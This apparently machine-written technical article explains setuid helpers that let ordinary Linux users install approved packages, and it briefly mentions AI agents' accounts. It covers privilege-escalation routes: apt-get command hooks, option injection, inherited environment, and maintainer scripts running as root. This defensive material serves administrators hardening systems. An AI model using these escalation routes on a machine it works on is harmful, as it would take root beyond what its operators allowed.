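# Letting users install packages without root: narrow setuid helpers on shared Linux machines, and their use for AI agents' accounts

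## What does it mean to hand out part of root's power on a shared machine?

A setuid install helper is a small privileged program that lets ordinary Linux users install software without giving them root, the account that can do anything on the machine. The administrator sets up the helper once and decides what it may do, and permitted users can then run it to perform that one operation. Linux users have asked for such a tool since at least 2000, and for about as long others have objected that a user who can install packages can take over the machine. The helper could also be used by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself and may have its own user account.

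Suppose a user on a university server with forty accounts needs a compiler, the program that turns source code into something the machine can run, and the server doesn't have the one her project requires. The package is free and would take a minute to install, but installing it requires root, so she writes to the administrator and waits. The administrator could instead give her the root password. She could then install the compiler herself, but she could also read or delete the other thirty-nine users' files, or lock everybody out.

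### User IDs, root and packages

Linux identifies users by number. According to Greg's Wiki's *Unix Permissions*, a file belongs to a user ID, and the command that lists files looks up the matching name to display. Every file also has three sets of permissions, one for its owner, one for a group of users and one for everybody else, and each set allows or denies reading, writing and executing. For example, the owner of a settings file marked `-rw-r--r--` can read and change it, while everybody else can only read it. When a process (a running program) tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares the process's user ID with the file's owner and applies the set that fits.

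Root is the user with number 0, and these checks do not stop it. Uekawa (2000) wrote on a Debian Linux mailing list that root can do anything from killing random processes to overwriting the disk with zeros. He added that confining a root user to one part of the directory tree hardly helps, because that user still faces the same kernel with the same privilege.

Software for all users goes into shared directories such as /usr/bin. Debian's policy is that packaged files should be owned by root, writable only by root and readable by everyone; the bug report *files installed by package manager should not be writable* (2020) concerns this passage. This protects the users from each other. If any of the forty could write to /usr/bin, she could replace the shared text editor with an altered copy, which would run with the permissions of whoever started it, including, sooner or later, the administrator.

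A package manager usually copies the files into those directories. The *APT User's Guide* (Gunthorpe, 1998) describes Debian's APT as a way to install and remove packages and to download new ones. The packages come from a repository, a server with a catalogue, and many include maintainer scripts, which the package manager runs as root during installation. APT's manual page on archive authentication describes how APT checks where a package came from. The catalogue lists a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, for every package. A file called Release lists the checksums of the catalogue files, and the archive's operators sign it with their key. APT checks the signature against the keys on the user's machine, then uses the checksums to verify the catalogue and the package. This detects changes made to a package on a mirror server or in transit, but not changes made by someone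 who has taken over the master server or stolen the key. A valid signature shows that a package comes from an archive whose maintainer the administrator has decided to trust, but the package may still be harmful. An approved repository is a source that the administrator has configured and whose key the machine accepts.

### A piece of root's power that every user already has

Linux users borrow root's power whenever they change their own passwords. Scrambled passwords were once stored in /etc/passwd, which everybody must be able to read because many programs look up user IDs in it. Anyone could therefore run a password-cracking program on them. The *Shadow Password HOWTO* explains that the Shadow Suite fixes this by moving the passwords to a separate file, usually /etc/shadow, which only root can read and write. Packt's *using suid and sgid on regular files* shows a machine where /etc/shadow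 grants no permissions to anybody, not even its owner, though root can still access it. Yet Maggie, an ordinary user in that example, can change her password by running `passwd` and entering her old password and a new one.

The setuid bit, a mark on a program file, makes this possible. According to Gordon College, it appears in a file listing as an s in place of the owner's x for "execute". It relies on each process having more than one user ID. The Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* defines the real user ID as the one that determines who owns the process, and the effective user ID as the one that determines what the process may do. (For files, Linux checks a separate filesystem user ID, but the kernel changes it whenever the effective ID changes, so the two normally agree.) In most programs, the real and effective IDs are the same. Suppose Maggie's user ID is 1001.

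1. Her shell starts a new process, with real and effective ID both 1001, and asks the kernel to run passwd in it.
2. The kernel finds the setuid bit on the program file, whose owner is root. Following the rule in the Linux Programmer's Manual's *EXECVE(2)*, it changes the effective ID to the owner's number, 0, and leaves the real ID at 1001.
3. The process opens /etc/shadow. Its effective ID is 0, so the kernel lets it.
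4. The program replaces Maggie's entry and exits. Her shell, a separate process, has had the number 1001 throughout.

Without the setuid bit, the program is useless to her. Frysinger (2012) noticed that a copy of passwd without the bit printed a password mismatch error for ordinary users when it could not read the password database, and he wrote a patch that makes it print "Permission denied" instead. Even when the bit is set, the kernel ignores it if the process has no_new_privs set, an irreversible setting that child processes inherit, or if the administrator has mounted the program's filesystem with the "nosuid" option. The kernel also ignores the bit when a debugger controls the process, because a caller who could rewrite the memory of a running root program would have root.

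In the second step, the kernel gives passwd all of root's access to files, not only the access it needs to change a password. Only passwd's own code restricts Maggie to her own entry, by checking the real user ID to see who called it. Bellovin (2005) explained in a lecture that the program also requires the old password so that someone with brief access to her session can't do permanent damage.

Bellovin then considered a help desk that has to reset forgotten passwords, which requires root. He proposed a setuid front end that checks whether the help desk may change the account, calls passwd, and logs what it does. To limit who can run a setuid program, he suggested removing execute permission for users outside its group and adding the permitted users to that group. A front end like this that installed packages instead of resetting passwords would be an install helper.

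### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The argument for such programs is older than Linux. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, including least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused. The user who lacks a compiler needs one change to the shared directories, and the root password grants far more than that. The passwd program is an example of what the paper calls a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can reach certain data and that others can call only at fixed entry points. The paper lists Unix among the few systems at the time that tried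 to let users build one.

Economy of mechanism, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, is a reason to keep a helper small. Normal use does not reveal an unwanted way in, because normal users do not try to find one. Somebody therefore has to inspect the code line by line, which works only if there is little of it. An install helper is harder to inspect than passwd because, although the helper may be only a page long, it starts a package manager that also runs as root. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a sign that the design needs another careful look.

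*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong when a privileged program works for other people. The story, which Hardy called nearly true, took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, on an operating system with protection much like that of Unix. A compiler was kept in a directory called SYSX, and the staff gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name (SYSX)BILL, the file that held the billing records. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

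Nobody had broken in. Hardy found the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file in SYSX, since somebody with rightful access might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to change the compiler for each new one. The code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from both its caller and its licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a privileged program that in this way uses its authority for a caller who lacks it.

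A setuid program is in the same position, with the caller's number as its real ID and the owner's as its effective ID. Slides from UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy* give it as an example of ambient authority, meaning authority that applies to whatever a process does without the process having to name it. Linux lets the program switch its effective ID between the two numbers. Tymshare added a similar call for "switching hats", but Hardy thought this was a poor fix because some applications soon needed more than two authorities. He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. Linux setuid programs do not work that way, so programmers have to guard against misuse in the code. An install helper that let the user name a log file and then opened that file as root would repeat the Tymshare accident, with every file on the machine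 at risk.

### The request and the objection, 2000 to 2003

On 26 November 2000, Mircea Luca asked debian-devel, the mailing list of Debian's developers, how to let a user install software with apt-get, APT's command-line tool, without the root password. In the message, *apt-get and The_User*, Luca said the software should preferably go into the user's home directory. The user must not be able to upgrade the whole distribution or remove packages that they had not installed. Luca suggested that one option might be a separate apt-get for users, compiled without certain options.

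Proulx (2000) replied that meeting the full request would take a good bit of programming. He suggested sudo, which runs chosen commands as root for chosen users, perhaps with a wrapper that set apt-get's options. Even that sounded like an ordeal to him, and he would simply let a competent user run apt-get through sudo. Benson (2000) thought this would almost certainly give the user control of the machine, since the user would only have to find a package with a security hole or get one he had made installed. Uekawa quoted an answer from Luca, who could not write the code himself but said he would file a feature request against apt-get.

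The subject came up again on debian-user in March 2001, in *allowing ordinary user (non-root) to run apt-get...dpkg* (Tautz, 2001). Tautz had in mind a large collection of computers with many users, and hoped to find out which packages people needed instead of installing a huge set by default. He considered group permissions, dismissed setuid as "not a good idea", and suggested a server on each machine that would take requests and install the packages.

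Benson (2001) answered that letting ordinary users install packages "is automatic full root access". Some packages ask questions during installation through a script that runs as root, and a user at the terminal could suspend the script and gain root. When an upgrade involves a configuration file that somebody has edited, dpkg, the program APT uses to unpack packages, offers to show the differences in a viewer that can start a shell, also as root. A user could also hear of a huge security hole in a package and install that package before the fix came out. Benson's rule was to let people install software for the whole machine only if one would trust them with the root password.

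The shell tricks require a terminal where the user can answer the package manager's questions, so a helper that never passes those questions on might prevent them. But the user could still wait for a flawed package and install it. The value of the whole proposal depends on whether the objection still holds against a helper that uses fixed repositories and passes on no questions.

In June 2003, readers of the Linux news site LWN argued about LindowsOS, a desktop system that ran everything as root so that its customers wouldn't need passwords. ballombe (2003), in *running as root is inherently wrong*, argued that setuid wrappers could do the tasks that need root, and that even the most crippled wrapper was safer than running everything as root. GreyWizard (2003), in *What happens to root then?*, replied that people who can log in and install packages without a passphrase are effectively running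 as root anyway, since a virus would install a small package containing malicious code. ballombe then proposed a setuid wrapper around apt-get, with a source list that points to LindowsOS and Debian, so that users can install packages "but only from reputable sources".

That addresses the virus, provided its author cannot get a package into either archive. It does not address Benson's flawed package, which may be in a reputable archive. The source list also depends on signature checks, which APT has made since version 0.6. With older versions, the list restricts the addresses that packages come from but leaves their contents unchecked.

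GreyWizard conceded that the arrangement might prevent accidents, such as dragging /usr to the trash. Saltzer and Schroeder had excluded this from their definition of protection. In their view, a system whose features only prevent mistakes does not provide any security. If Benson is right, an install helper also only prevents mistakes. It would still be worth having among forty well-meaning colleagues, but it would not stop a hostile one.

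Between asking the administrator and giving everyone unlimited sudo, these exchanges already contain several options:

- The user builds the program from source in her home directory, as Sadler (2000) and Benson both advised. This needs no root, but dpkg keeps a single record for the whole system, and the private copy is not in it.
- The administrator opens the package manager's own files to a group of users. Benson's reply was that this achieves nothing, because every Debian package also writes to places that only root can change.
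- A sudo rule lets named users run apt-get as root.
- A setuid helper runs the package manager with repositories and options that the administrator has fixed.
- An install service, a background process running as root, receives requests and decides on each. On current systems it can consult polkit, the component that tells a privileged service what a given user may do.

With a sudo rule, a setuid helper or an install service, the package manager runs as root at an ordinary user's request, so Benson's objection applies to all three.

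## How does a setuid helper that only installs packages work?

A working install helper can be as short as about five lines of C. A user called kzl posted one on Security Stack Exchange for systems without sudo, such as a Docker container (an isolated environment with its own copy of the system's files). The program sets up a fixed list of environment variables, which are named settings that a process normally inherits from the process that started it. It calls `setuid(0)` to become root, then replaces itself with `/usr/bin/apt-get`, passing on every argument the caller typed. kzl wanted people to be able to install, remove and update packages from a curated repository, and asked what vulnerabilities the program might have.

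Much of this wrapper is sound. It calls apt-get by its full path, so the caller can't substitute another program with the same name. It runs apt-get directly rather than through a shell, so semicolons and quotation marks in arguments have no special effect. It also discards the caller's environment variables, some of which can change what apt-get does.

The wrapper is written in C because Linux ignores the setuid bit on scripts (Linux man-pages, *execve*, 2026), which are text files that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. A helper written as a shell script therefore runs with the caller's own privileges and fails, even with the bit set. If Linux honored the bit, a caller could swap the script after the kernel looked at it but before the interpreter opened it by name, which is a check-to-use race. Simpson (1997) published a small compiled wrapper that starts a script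 from a location fixed at compile time and passes it all the caller's parameters.

The setuid bit changes only the effective user ID, but calling `setuid(0)` when root's privileges are already in effect changes the real user ID too. According to kzl, apt-get checks the real ID, so the bit alone would not be enough.

### Package managers can start other programs

The wrapper is risky because anyone who can run it can give apt-get any instruction that root could. In August, Tim (2021) posted *Debian package manager privilege escalation attack* to the debian-devel mailing list, about an article describing attacks by a user who is not an administrator but has a sudo rule for the package manager. Tim had tried the attacks on Debian 11, and they produced a root shell.

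Nobody who answered thought this was a flaw in APT. wRAR (2021) compared it to allowing sudo for the text editor vim. A restricted sudo rule allows more than it appears to when the permitted program can run other programs, because those also run as root. Kern (2021) agreed that the danger was common knowledge among older administrators, but pointed out that wanting to let users install packages on shared machines is just as common.

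apt-get can start other programs in several ways. One class of setting attaches a command to a stage of its work, such as refreshing the catalogue of packages. These settings have ordinary uses. On some desktop systems, for example, one of them tells the graphical software manager that the catalogue has changed. But a caller who can supply such a setting as an argument gets to choose the command, and apt-get runs it as root.

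Debian's security tracker entry *CVE-2026-52817* describes a sudo rule in Linuxfabrik Monitoring Plugins, a set of programs that check the state of servers. The rule let the monitoring account run apt-get as root with any arguments, although the plugin only needed to refresh the package catalogue. An attacker who already controlled the monitoring account could attach a command to the refresh and take over the machine. Version 5.1.0 fixed the rule, and OSV's *CVE-2026-52817* (2026) dates the flaw's publication to 18 August 2026.

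Other settings change where packages come from. Kalnischkies (2021) explained in the debian-devel thread that a caller who can supply configuration to APT can do more or less anything, such as point it at their own repository containing a harmful package. The caller can supply the configuration as an option, in a file named by an option, or in a file named by an environment variable. The wrapper's fixed environment blocks only the last of these. A caller can also bypass the curated repository by giving APT the path of a package file on disk, which APT has accepted directly since 2014.

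APT also opens other programs for the user's benefit. Benson warned in 2001 that a user could start a shell from the prompt about an edited configuration file, and a message that Kern quoted shows that this still worked twenty years later. Kalnischkies also discussed pagers, which show long texts one screen at a time. He would have liked APT to run them as the user who had called sudo, but saw that this would take some design work.

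Administrators have long made this mistake. In *Apt-get for users* (2003), a Debian thread, Matt Zimmerman called sudo for apt-get equivalent in security to unrestricted root access. Bob Proulx agreed, but considered it an improvement for his users, who had previously had full root on their machines and were used to editing files anywhere. In *Installing Packages as Another User With Sudo*, Grant (2018) asked the sudo users' list for help with an account called "packager". According to a comment in the configuration, the account was meant only to install packages, but the rule below it let the account run apt, aptitude and dpkg as root with any arguments.

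Kyle (2021) proposed something close to an install helper in the thread. APT would be setuid, check that the caller was root or in a particular group, and let group members install only from repositories signed with a key the system already trusts. wRAR replied, "Please don't". The signature rule would block attacks that rely on a package's contents, but a group member could still make APT run a process. wRAR thought a wrapper might work, but that one could then just use PackageKit, an existing install service.

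### Option injection

The wrapper is still unsafe if it takes only the package name from the caller and puts the word "install" in front of it. A program receives its arguments as a plain list of strings, with nothing to mark which are options and which are names. apt-get treats a string that begins with a hyphen as an option, even after "install", so a caller can type an option where the wrapper expects a name. This is called option injection, and it works even if the wrapper runs apt-get without a shell.

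Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18157* (2026) describes a flaw in yggdrasil-worker-package-manager, a program that passes package requests to the system's package manager. Its APT code accepted package names that began with a hyphen, which apt-get read as options. This let a user with an ordinary account on the machine run code as root. Red Hat gave the flaw a draft severity of 7.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-18157* (2026), the entry in the US vulnerability database, classes it as argument injection, the general term for this kind of flaw.

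Alpine Linux used a more carefully designed setuid helper, and it failed too. The helper, *abuild-sudo.c* (Copa, 2012), gives members of the abuild group limited root privileges. It checks that the caller belongs to the group and that the requested command is on a fixed list, which contains the tools for adding users and groups, Alpine's package manager apk, and a cleanup program. It then refuses the request if the arguments include one particular option, which would make apk accept untrusted packages. It passes on all other arguments.

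apk had another option that did the same damage. According to OSV's *CVE-2019-12875* (2019), a member of the group could name a different directory of signing keys, so that apk accepted an untrusted key and installed a package signed with it. The flaw affected versions up to 3.4.0, so it was still there seven years after the date in the source file. To make a list of forbidden options, the helper's author has to know every dangerous option that the package manager has. New ones also appear. Kalnischkies warned that the APT team might at any time add an innocent option that derails somebody's wrapper, and gave the 2014 change to package files as an example.

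The defence is to accept only a package name and to check that it is one. If the name must begin with a letter or digit, it can't be an option. Many command-line programs, including apt-get, also recognise an end-of-options marker and treat every string after it as data. A helper should use both the check and the marker, because the marker still works if somebody later loosens the check.

### A helper that accepts one package name

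Allbery (2021) gave a rule in the debian-devel thread that fits all these cases: a program with extra privilege should be a custom wrapper that does only one thing, not a general tool that may have other options or change later. He would rather have users send requests to a separate service, since he considers setuid programs "a giant pile of foot-guns". Kalnischkies named dd-schroot-cmd, an existing Debian command, as a good example of such a wrapper, though he was fairly sure that somebody truly hostile could get around it with enough effort.

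The following pseudocode applies Allbery's rule to a setuid helper. The group's name and the file's location are examples.

```
GROUP     = "pkginstall"
ALLOWLIST = "/etc/pkghelper/allowed"    # only root can write to it
PATTERN   = one of a-z 0-9, then 1 to 99 of a-z 0-9 + . -

main(arguments):
    caller = real user ID
    reset the state inherited from the caller

    if caller is not in GROUP:                 refuse(NOT_PERMITTED)
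    if there is not exactly one argument:      refuse(BAD_REQUEST)
    name = the argument
    if the whole name does not fit PATTERN:    refuse(BAD_REQUEST)
    if name is not a full line of ALLOWLIST:   refuse(NOT_ON_LIST)

    set all user and group IDs to 0, and check that they are 0
    take the lock, or refuse(BUSY)
    write caller and name to the log

    command = apt-get's full path, fixed options, "install",
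              end-of-options marker, name
    result  = run command with a fixed environment,
              no input and no terminal

    write result to the log
    release the lock
    return OK if apt-get succeeded, otherwise INSTALL_FAILED

refuse(reason):
    write caller, arguments and reason to the log
    exit with reason
```

The administrator can also restrict the program file to the group, as Bellovin suggested for his password tool, so that other users can't start it. The check inside the helper is still useful because the kernel uses the list of groups that a process inherits from login, and a user removed from the group keeps the old list until she logs out. Copa's program reads the same list, but a helper that looks the caller up in the system's group database refuses her at once.

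The pattern follows Debian's rules for package names, which allow lower-case letters, digits, plus signs, full stops and hyphens. It excludes slashes, so the caller can't give a file path, and equals signs, which apt-get uses to request a particular version. A caller who could choose the version might pick an old one with a known security hole, if the repository still offered it.

The allowlist limits users to packages the administrator has considered, and it also rejects some strings that the pattern accepts. For example, apt-get treats a hyphen at the end of a name as a request to remove the package. The pattern must permit hyphens because many package names contain them, and it doesn't forbid one at the end. But "gfortran-" isn't on the allowlist even if "gfortran" is, so the helper rejects it. The helper must compare the whole line, because searching the file for matching text would also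 accept any fragment of a permitted name.

Everything else in the command is a constant. With the fixed options, apt-get proceeds without confirmation, keeps edited configuration files, and stops if the installation would remove another package. A setting in the fixed environment prevents packages from prompting the user during installation. The repositories and trusted keys come from APT's normal configuration, which root owns. The permissions on the directories above a configuration file matter as much as those on the file, because a user who can write to the file's directory can rename the file and put another in its place.

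A scheduled job run by root can refresh the package catalogue once a day, so the helper doesn't do this and users need only the install operation.

APT has its own locks, but the helper's lock lets it tell a second caller immediately that the system is busy. The lock file must be in a directory that only root can open, or any user could hold the lock and block everybody else. When the helper logs a refused argument, it should shorten it and replace its control characters, because a caller could otherwise use a line break to forge a log entry. The caller gets a status code and a short message, and apt-get's full output goes to the log.

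### What the helper inherits from its caller

When a process starts a new program, the kernel discards the old program's memory and restores the default response to any signal that the old program handled itself. (A signal is a short message to a process, such as the one that Ctrl-C sends to stop it.) But according to the Linux man-pages, as a general rule the process keeps all its attributes except those on a list of exceptions, and the setuid bit changes little about this. The helper therefore starts as root but inherits attributes that an ordinary user has set.

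Environment variables are the best-known danger, and Linux removes part of it. Before the helper's own code runs, the dynamic linker loads the shared libraries the program needs, and users can set certain variables to make it load others. Linux man-pages' *ld.so(8)* describes a secure-execution mode in which the linker ignores some of these settings. One condition that turns this mode on is a difference between the real and effective user IDs, which is usual for a setuid program. Kerrisk, in *ld.so.8*, adds that the system deletes the ignored variables from the environment.

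A helper should not rely on this deletion. *environment cleaning of unsecvars by setuid/gid programs not documented*, a bug report about glibc, the C library most Linux systems use, warned that the deletion may make programs less secure, because programmers may assume they no longer need to clean the environment themselves. The report explains that glibc deletes only the variables it uses itself. Variables that belong to other libraries or applications can be just as dangerous. One example is the variable that names an APT configuration file. The report recommends keeping a small set of known variables and deleting the rest.

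Clearing the environment matters more once the helper sets its real user ID to 0. The real and effective IDs then match, so a mismatch no longer puts apt-get in secure-execution mode, and any variable still in the environment can take full effect on apt-get and every program it starts. kzl's wrapper avoids this by passing a fixed environment, whereas Copa's program sets the user's name and passes on whatever else is left. An install helper needs only a search path of system directories, root's home directory, a language setting, and the setting that turns off questions.

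The helper can't protect itself against a flaw in the linker, because the linker reads the environment before the helper's own code runs. One privilege escalation flaw involved an environment variable for "tunables", settings that adjust glibc's internal behaviour. Afterwards, Göttsche (2023), in *ld.so*, proposed to Debian that glibc stop supporting tunables altogether in secure-execution mode, to reduce the effect of future mistakes in that code. Debian closed the report in July 2025. Until a fix reaches the machine, a flaw of this kind may expose every setuid program on it, including a perfectly written install helper.

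The rest of the inherited state is simpler to reset.

| Inherited state | What a caller could do with it | How the helper resets it |
|---|---|---|
| Open files | Close the error output, so that the next file the helper opens takes its number and receives error messages | Open /dev/null, a file that discards everything, wherever standard input, output or error is missing, and close all other files |
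| Working directory | Start the helper among files of the caller's choosing, which a program might read by a relative name | Change to the top directory, / |
| File-creation mask | Make new files writable by everybody | Set a mask that allows only the owner to write |
| Resource limits | Set a tiny maximum file size, so that the installation breaks off halfway | Set limits from constants |
| Signals | Ignore the signal that reports the end of a child process, so that the helper can't collect apt-get's result | Restore the defaults, unblock all signals and cancel any alarm |
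| Terminal | Interrupt the installation from the keyboard, or answer a prompt | Run apt-get in a new session with no terminal and no input, and ignore keyboard signals in the helper until apt-get finishes |
| Supplementary groups | Leave the root process with the caller's group memberships | Replace the list with root's own |

The signal for child processes is an unusual case, since a program may have good reasons to ignore it. When a program that ignores the signal starts a new one, POSIX allows the system either to reset that setting or to keep it, and Linux keeps it, according to Linux man-pages. The first string in the argument list is by convention the program's own name, but Linux allows a caller to supply an empty list. Copa's program reads the first string to find out which command the caller wants, without checking that the string exists. The helper in the pseudocode has to count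 its arguments before it reads any of them.

### Real, effective and saved user IDs

Besides its real and effective user IDs, a process has a saved user ID, which it can later make its effective ID again. When the kernel starts a setuid program, it copies the new effective ID into the saved ID. If user 1004 starts the helper, the process has a real ID of 1004, and its effective and saved IDs are both 0 (root). The process can give up root temporarily by setting its effective ID to 1004 and leaving its saved ID at 0. To give up root permanently, it has to set all three IDs to 1004.

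In *Setuid Demystified* (2002), Chen, Wagner and Dean compared the calls that change a process's user IDs in Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD. They read the kernels' source code and wrote software that tried the calls on running systems and built a model of every state a process could reach. They judged `setuid()` the most confusing of the calls. On Linux, it sets all three IDs if the process has root's privileges and otherwise sets only the effective one, but it reports success in both cases.

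The paper describes how this affected sendmail, a mail program that was setuid root in version 8.10.1. Before carrying out risky instructions from a user, sendmail called `setuid()` with the user's ID to give up root permanently. Linux kernels before 2.2.16 had a bug that let a malicious user start sendmail without the privilege that makes the call change all three IDs. The call then changed the effective ID, left 0 in the saved ID, and returned success. An attacker who then took over sendmail could switch back to root.

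Chen and colleagues recommend `setresuid()` instead, which takes all three IDs as arguments and changes either all of them or none. The program should check the result and then read the IDs back. A program giving up privileges should change its group IDs first, because without root it may no longer be allowed to change them. The paper does not cover supplementary groups. According to *setuid demystified* (2008), a personal blog post, the paper turned out to have serious flaws and a follow-up article revised it, so a programmer should read both the paper and the follow-up.

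An install helper instead goes from partly root to fully root, and the call is less likely to go wrong. If `setuid(0)` failed in kzl's wrapper, which doesn't check the result, apt-get would see the caller's real ID and presumably refuse to work. Still, according to the Linux man-pages, these calls could fail in kernels from 2.6.0 to 3.0 when a user had too many processes, and programs often caused security holes by assuming success. kzl's wrapper also leaves the group ID unchanged, so files that an installation script creates could belong to the caller's group. Copa's program sets the group to root's to prevent such differences from an installation through sudo.

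The helper should set its real, effective and saved user IDs to 0 (root) before it takes the lock. User IDs control who may send signals to a process, according to the Linux man-pages, and a user may signal a process whose real ID is hers. If the helper still had her real ID, she could pause it while it held the lock, and nobody else could install anything. Once all three IDs are 0, the kernel rejects her signals.

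The helper could also run the early checks with its effective user ID set to 1004, then switch back to root. This would help if a faulty check opened the wrong file. However, a caller who gained control of the helper's code could still regain root, because the saved user ID would still be 0. The two extra ID changes would also make the program harder to inspect. With only four checks, the simpler version is probably better.

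### One request that succeeds and one that fails

Suppose the user who needed a compiler has user ID 1004 and belongs to the group pkginstall. Her project is in Fortran, so she runs the helper with the argument "gfortran", which is on the allowlist.

1. The kernel finds that her group may execute the file and starts it with real ID 1004, effective ID 0 and saved ID 0. The linker sees that the first two differ and deletes the variables that it considers unsafe.
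2. The helper records 1004 as the caller. It discards the remaining environment, closes stray files, moves to the top directory, and resets the other items in the table.
3. It looks up 1004 in the group database and finds her in pkginstall.
4. It counts one argument. "gfortran" consists of eight lower-case letters, so it fits the pattern, and it is a full line of the allowlist.
5. The helper sets its group IDs and then its user IDs to 0 and reads them back. It takes the lock and writes "1004, gfortran" and the time to the log.
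6. It starts apt-get with the fixed options and environment. apt-get reads root's configuration, verifies the downloads against the approved repository's signature, and installs gfortran and the packages that it depends on. Their maintainer scripts run as root, and the helper has no control over what they do.
7. apt-get reports success. The helper logs the result, releases the lock and returns OK.

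A week later she tries "gfortran-", with a hyphen at the end. She is still in the group, and she passes one argument whose characters all fit the pattern. But the string isn't on the allowlist, so the helper logs the request and exits with NOT_ON_LIST before taking the lock or starting apt-get. Without the allowlist, apt-get would have treated the string as a request to remove the compiler, and only the fixed option against removals would have stopped it. A string with a leading hyphen would have failed one step earlier, at the pattern check.

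### Testing the helper before deployment

The administrator should test the helper from an ordinary account on a spare or virtual machine with the same configuration. For refused requests, the test should check both that an error message appears and that apt-get never starts.

- **Malformed requests.** Try no argument, an empty argument, two names, a hyphen at either end, a slash, an equals sign, a capital letter, an accented letter and a very long name. Also try a permitted name followed by a line break, since some pattern-matching functions ignore a line break at the end.
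- **Hostile surroundings.** Start the helper with unusual environment variables, closed output files, a very small file-size limit, ignored signals and a mask that makes new files writable by everybody. Then compare the owners, groups and permissions of the installed files with those from an installation by root.
- **Group membership.** Remove a user from the group while she is logged in, and check that the helper refuses her next request.
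- **Interruptions.** Send two requests at once. Press Ctrl-C during an installation, close the terminal, and try to pause the process from another window. The installation should finish and the lock should become free.
- **Permissions.** Check that no ordinary user can write to the helper, its allowlist, the lock, the log, APT's configuration, or any directory above them.
- **Every name on the allowlist.** apt-get has a simulation mode that shows what an installation would do. Look for dependencies that the administrator would not have approved, and for removals. Names that have disappeared from the repository need attention too, because apt-get can treat an unknown name with a full stop in it as a search pattern and install whatever matches.

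Someone who didn't write the helper should also review its code and configuration. Allbery reported finding ways to gain privileges in almost every non-trivial sudo configuration he had looked at. He blamed the configuration writers' misunderstanding of what sudo can and can't do, not bugs in sudo. Someone writing an install helper could misunderstand apt-get in the same way, and their tests would then miss whatever they had misunderstood.

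The administrator should repeat the tests after every upgrade of the package manager. As wRAR pointed out, a program that was once safe to allow can later gain new features. The helper's callers can't use new options, but an upgrade could still change what the helper's fixed options do or how the package manager reads package names.

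## Does permission to install approved packages amount to root?

If Benson's 2001 objection holds, users of an install helper like the one above can take over the machine even if the helper has no bugs. Whether the objection holds depends on who decides what the packages contain.

A user who can supply her own package has root. If she can install anything from a signed repository, the people who publish there have root, and she chooses which of their programs to install. Researchers have shown on Fedora that this choice can be enough to get root. If she can only choose from a short allowlist, whether she can get root depends on the listed packages, which the administrator can examine in advance.

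### What a package can change during installation

In July 2015, a user on sudo's mailing list worried about letting people run apt-get. Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, replied that the concern should be the packages instead, because they contain scripts that run as root and an attacker would put malicious code there. Bradshaw (2015), in *sudo & apt-get*, agreed and added that even a package without a malicious script installs potentially arbitrary files as root.

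Most maintainer scripts do routine work. On Debian they create accounts for services, register those services and start them, according to UntrustedDebs, a Debian Wiki page that the Debian developer Antoine Beaupré began in August 2015. But dpkg puts no limit on what the scripts do, and it lets a package put files anywhere with any permissions. It won't overwrite a file that belongs to another package unless the new package declares that it replaces the other one or uses a dpkg feature that moves the other package's file aside.

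Removing the scripts from packages would not be enough to prevent root access. In *Limiting the power of packages*, Beaupré (2018) quotes fellow Debian developer Paul Wise's list of files that can lead to root just by being on the disk.

| File in the package | What it can do after installation |
|---|---|
| A setuid program owned by root | Give anyone who may start it a process with root's effective user ID |
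| A scheduled job | Run a command as root at fixed times |
| A systemd unit, which describes a service | Run a program as root when the machine starts |
| A sudo configuration file | Let a named user run commands as root |
| A signing key for APT | Make the machine accept packages from whoever has the matching private key |

Jover (2018), who maintains dpkg, added less obvious routes to root in the same thread. Some privileged programs look for another program by name and start it if it exists, so a package that only puts an ordinary file in /usr/bin can end up running as root. A package can also depend on a vulnerable program, which APT will then install. Wise argued that the number of such routes depends on what else the machine has installed, so nobody can list them all for every machine.

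### A package that the user supplies

If the user controls the contents of the package, she can write the script that runs as root, so permission to install it amounts to root. Richard Hughes, who wrote the install service PackageKit, said in *PackageKit Misconceptions* (2007) that once a malicious package is putting files in random places as root, security on the system is essentially lost.

Adding a repository has the same effect as supplying a package, since the repository's owner can publish a new one at any time. A repository can also be added without anybody deciding to add it. According to *Limiting the power of package installation in Debian*, a report on the news site LWN, the maintainer scripts of outside packages such as Skype and Chrome sometimes add their vendor's repository and key to APT's configuration. Vendors do this so that security updates arrive safely, but it also means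 that one installation can make a vendor a lasting source of code that runs as root.

The helper already rejects file paths and prevents callers from changing APT's configuration. Its allowlist should also exclude any package that adds a repository or a key when installed.

### A free choice from a signed repository

With an official repository, anyone who can publish there, or who breaks into their systems, can give the machine a harmful package. The Debian Wiki page describes three ways to do this: steal a developer's key from their computer, break into one of the project's servers and bypass the key checks, or misuse the key that signs the archive. Any package would work, because every package can run scripts as root. In a comment on the LWN article, Beaupré wrote that he did not personally know all of Debian's 600 or so developers and would rather not have to trust them.

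The administrator accepted that risk by installing Debian, and the helper barely changes it. The helper does add the risk of a flawed package, which Benson warned about, because a user who can install any program in the repository can look for one with a security hole.

The French security firm Sysdream tested this on Fedora and described the work in *Abusing PackageKit on Fedora/CentOS for fun & profit (from wheel to root)*. Members of the wheel group, whom Fedora treats as administrators, could install packages through PackageKit without entering a password. According to a comment in PackageKit's configuration, signed packages from signed repositories could not be used to exploit a system. Sysdream downloaded every package in Fedora's repository to check that claim.

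Sysdream first searched the installation scripts for a few suspicious keywords. The script of sqliteODBC, a database driver, wrote a temporary file under a predictable name in a directory shared by all users, then read it back as root. A user could change the file in between (a check-to-use race) and make programs that use the driver's configuration load the user's code. Sysdream found no program that would load this code during the installation, so the flaw (CVE-2020-12050) helped an attacker only on machines where some privileged service used such drivers.

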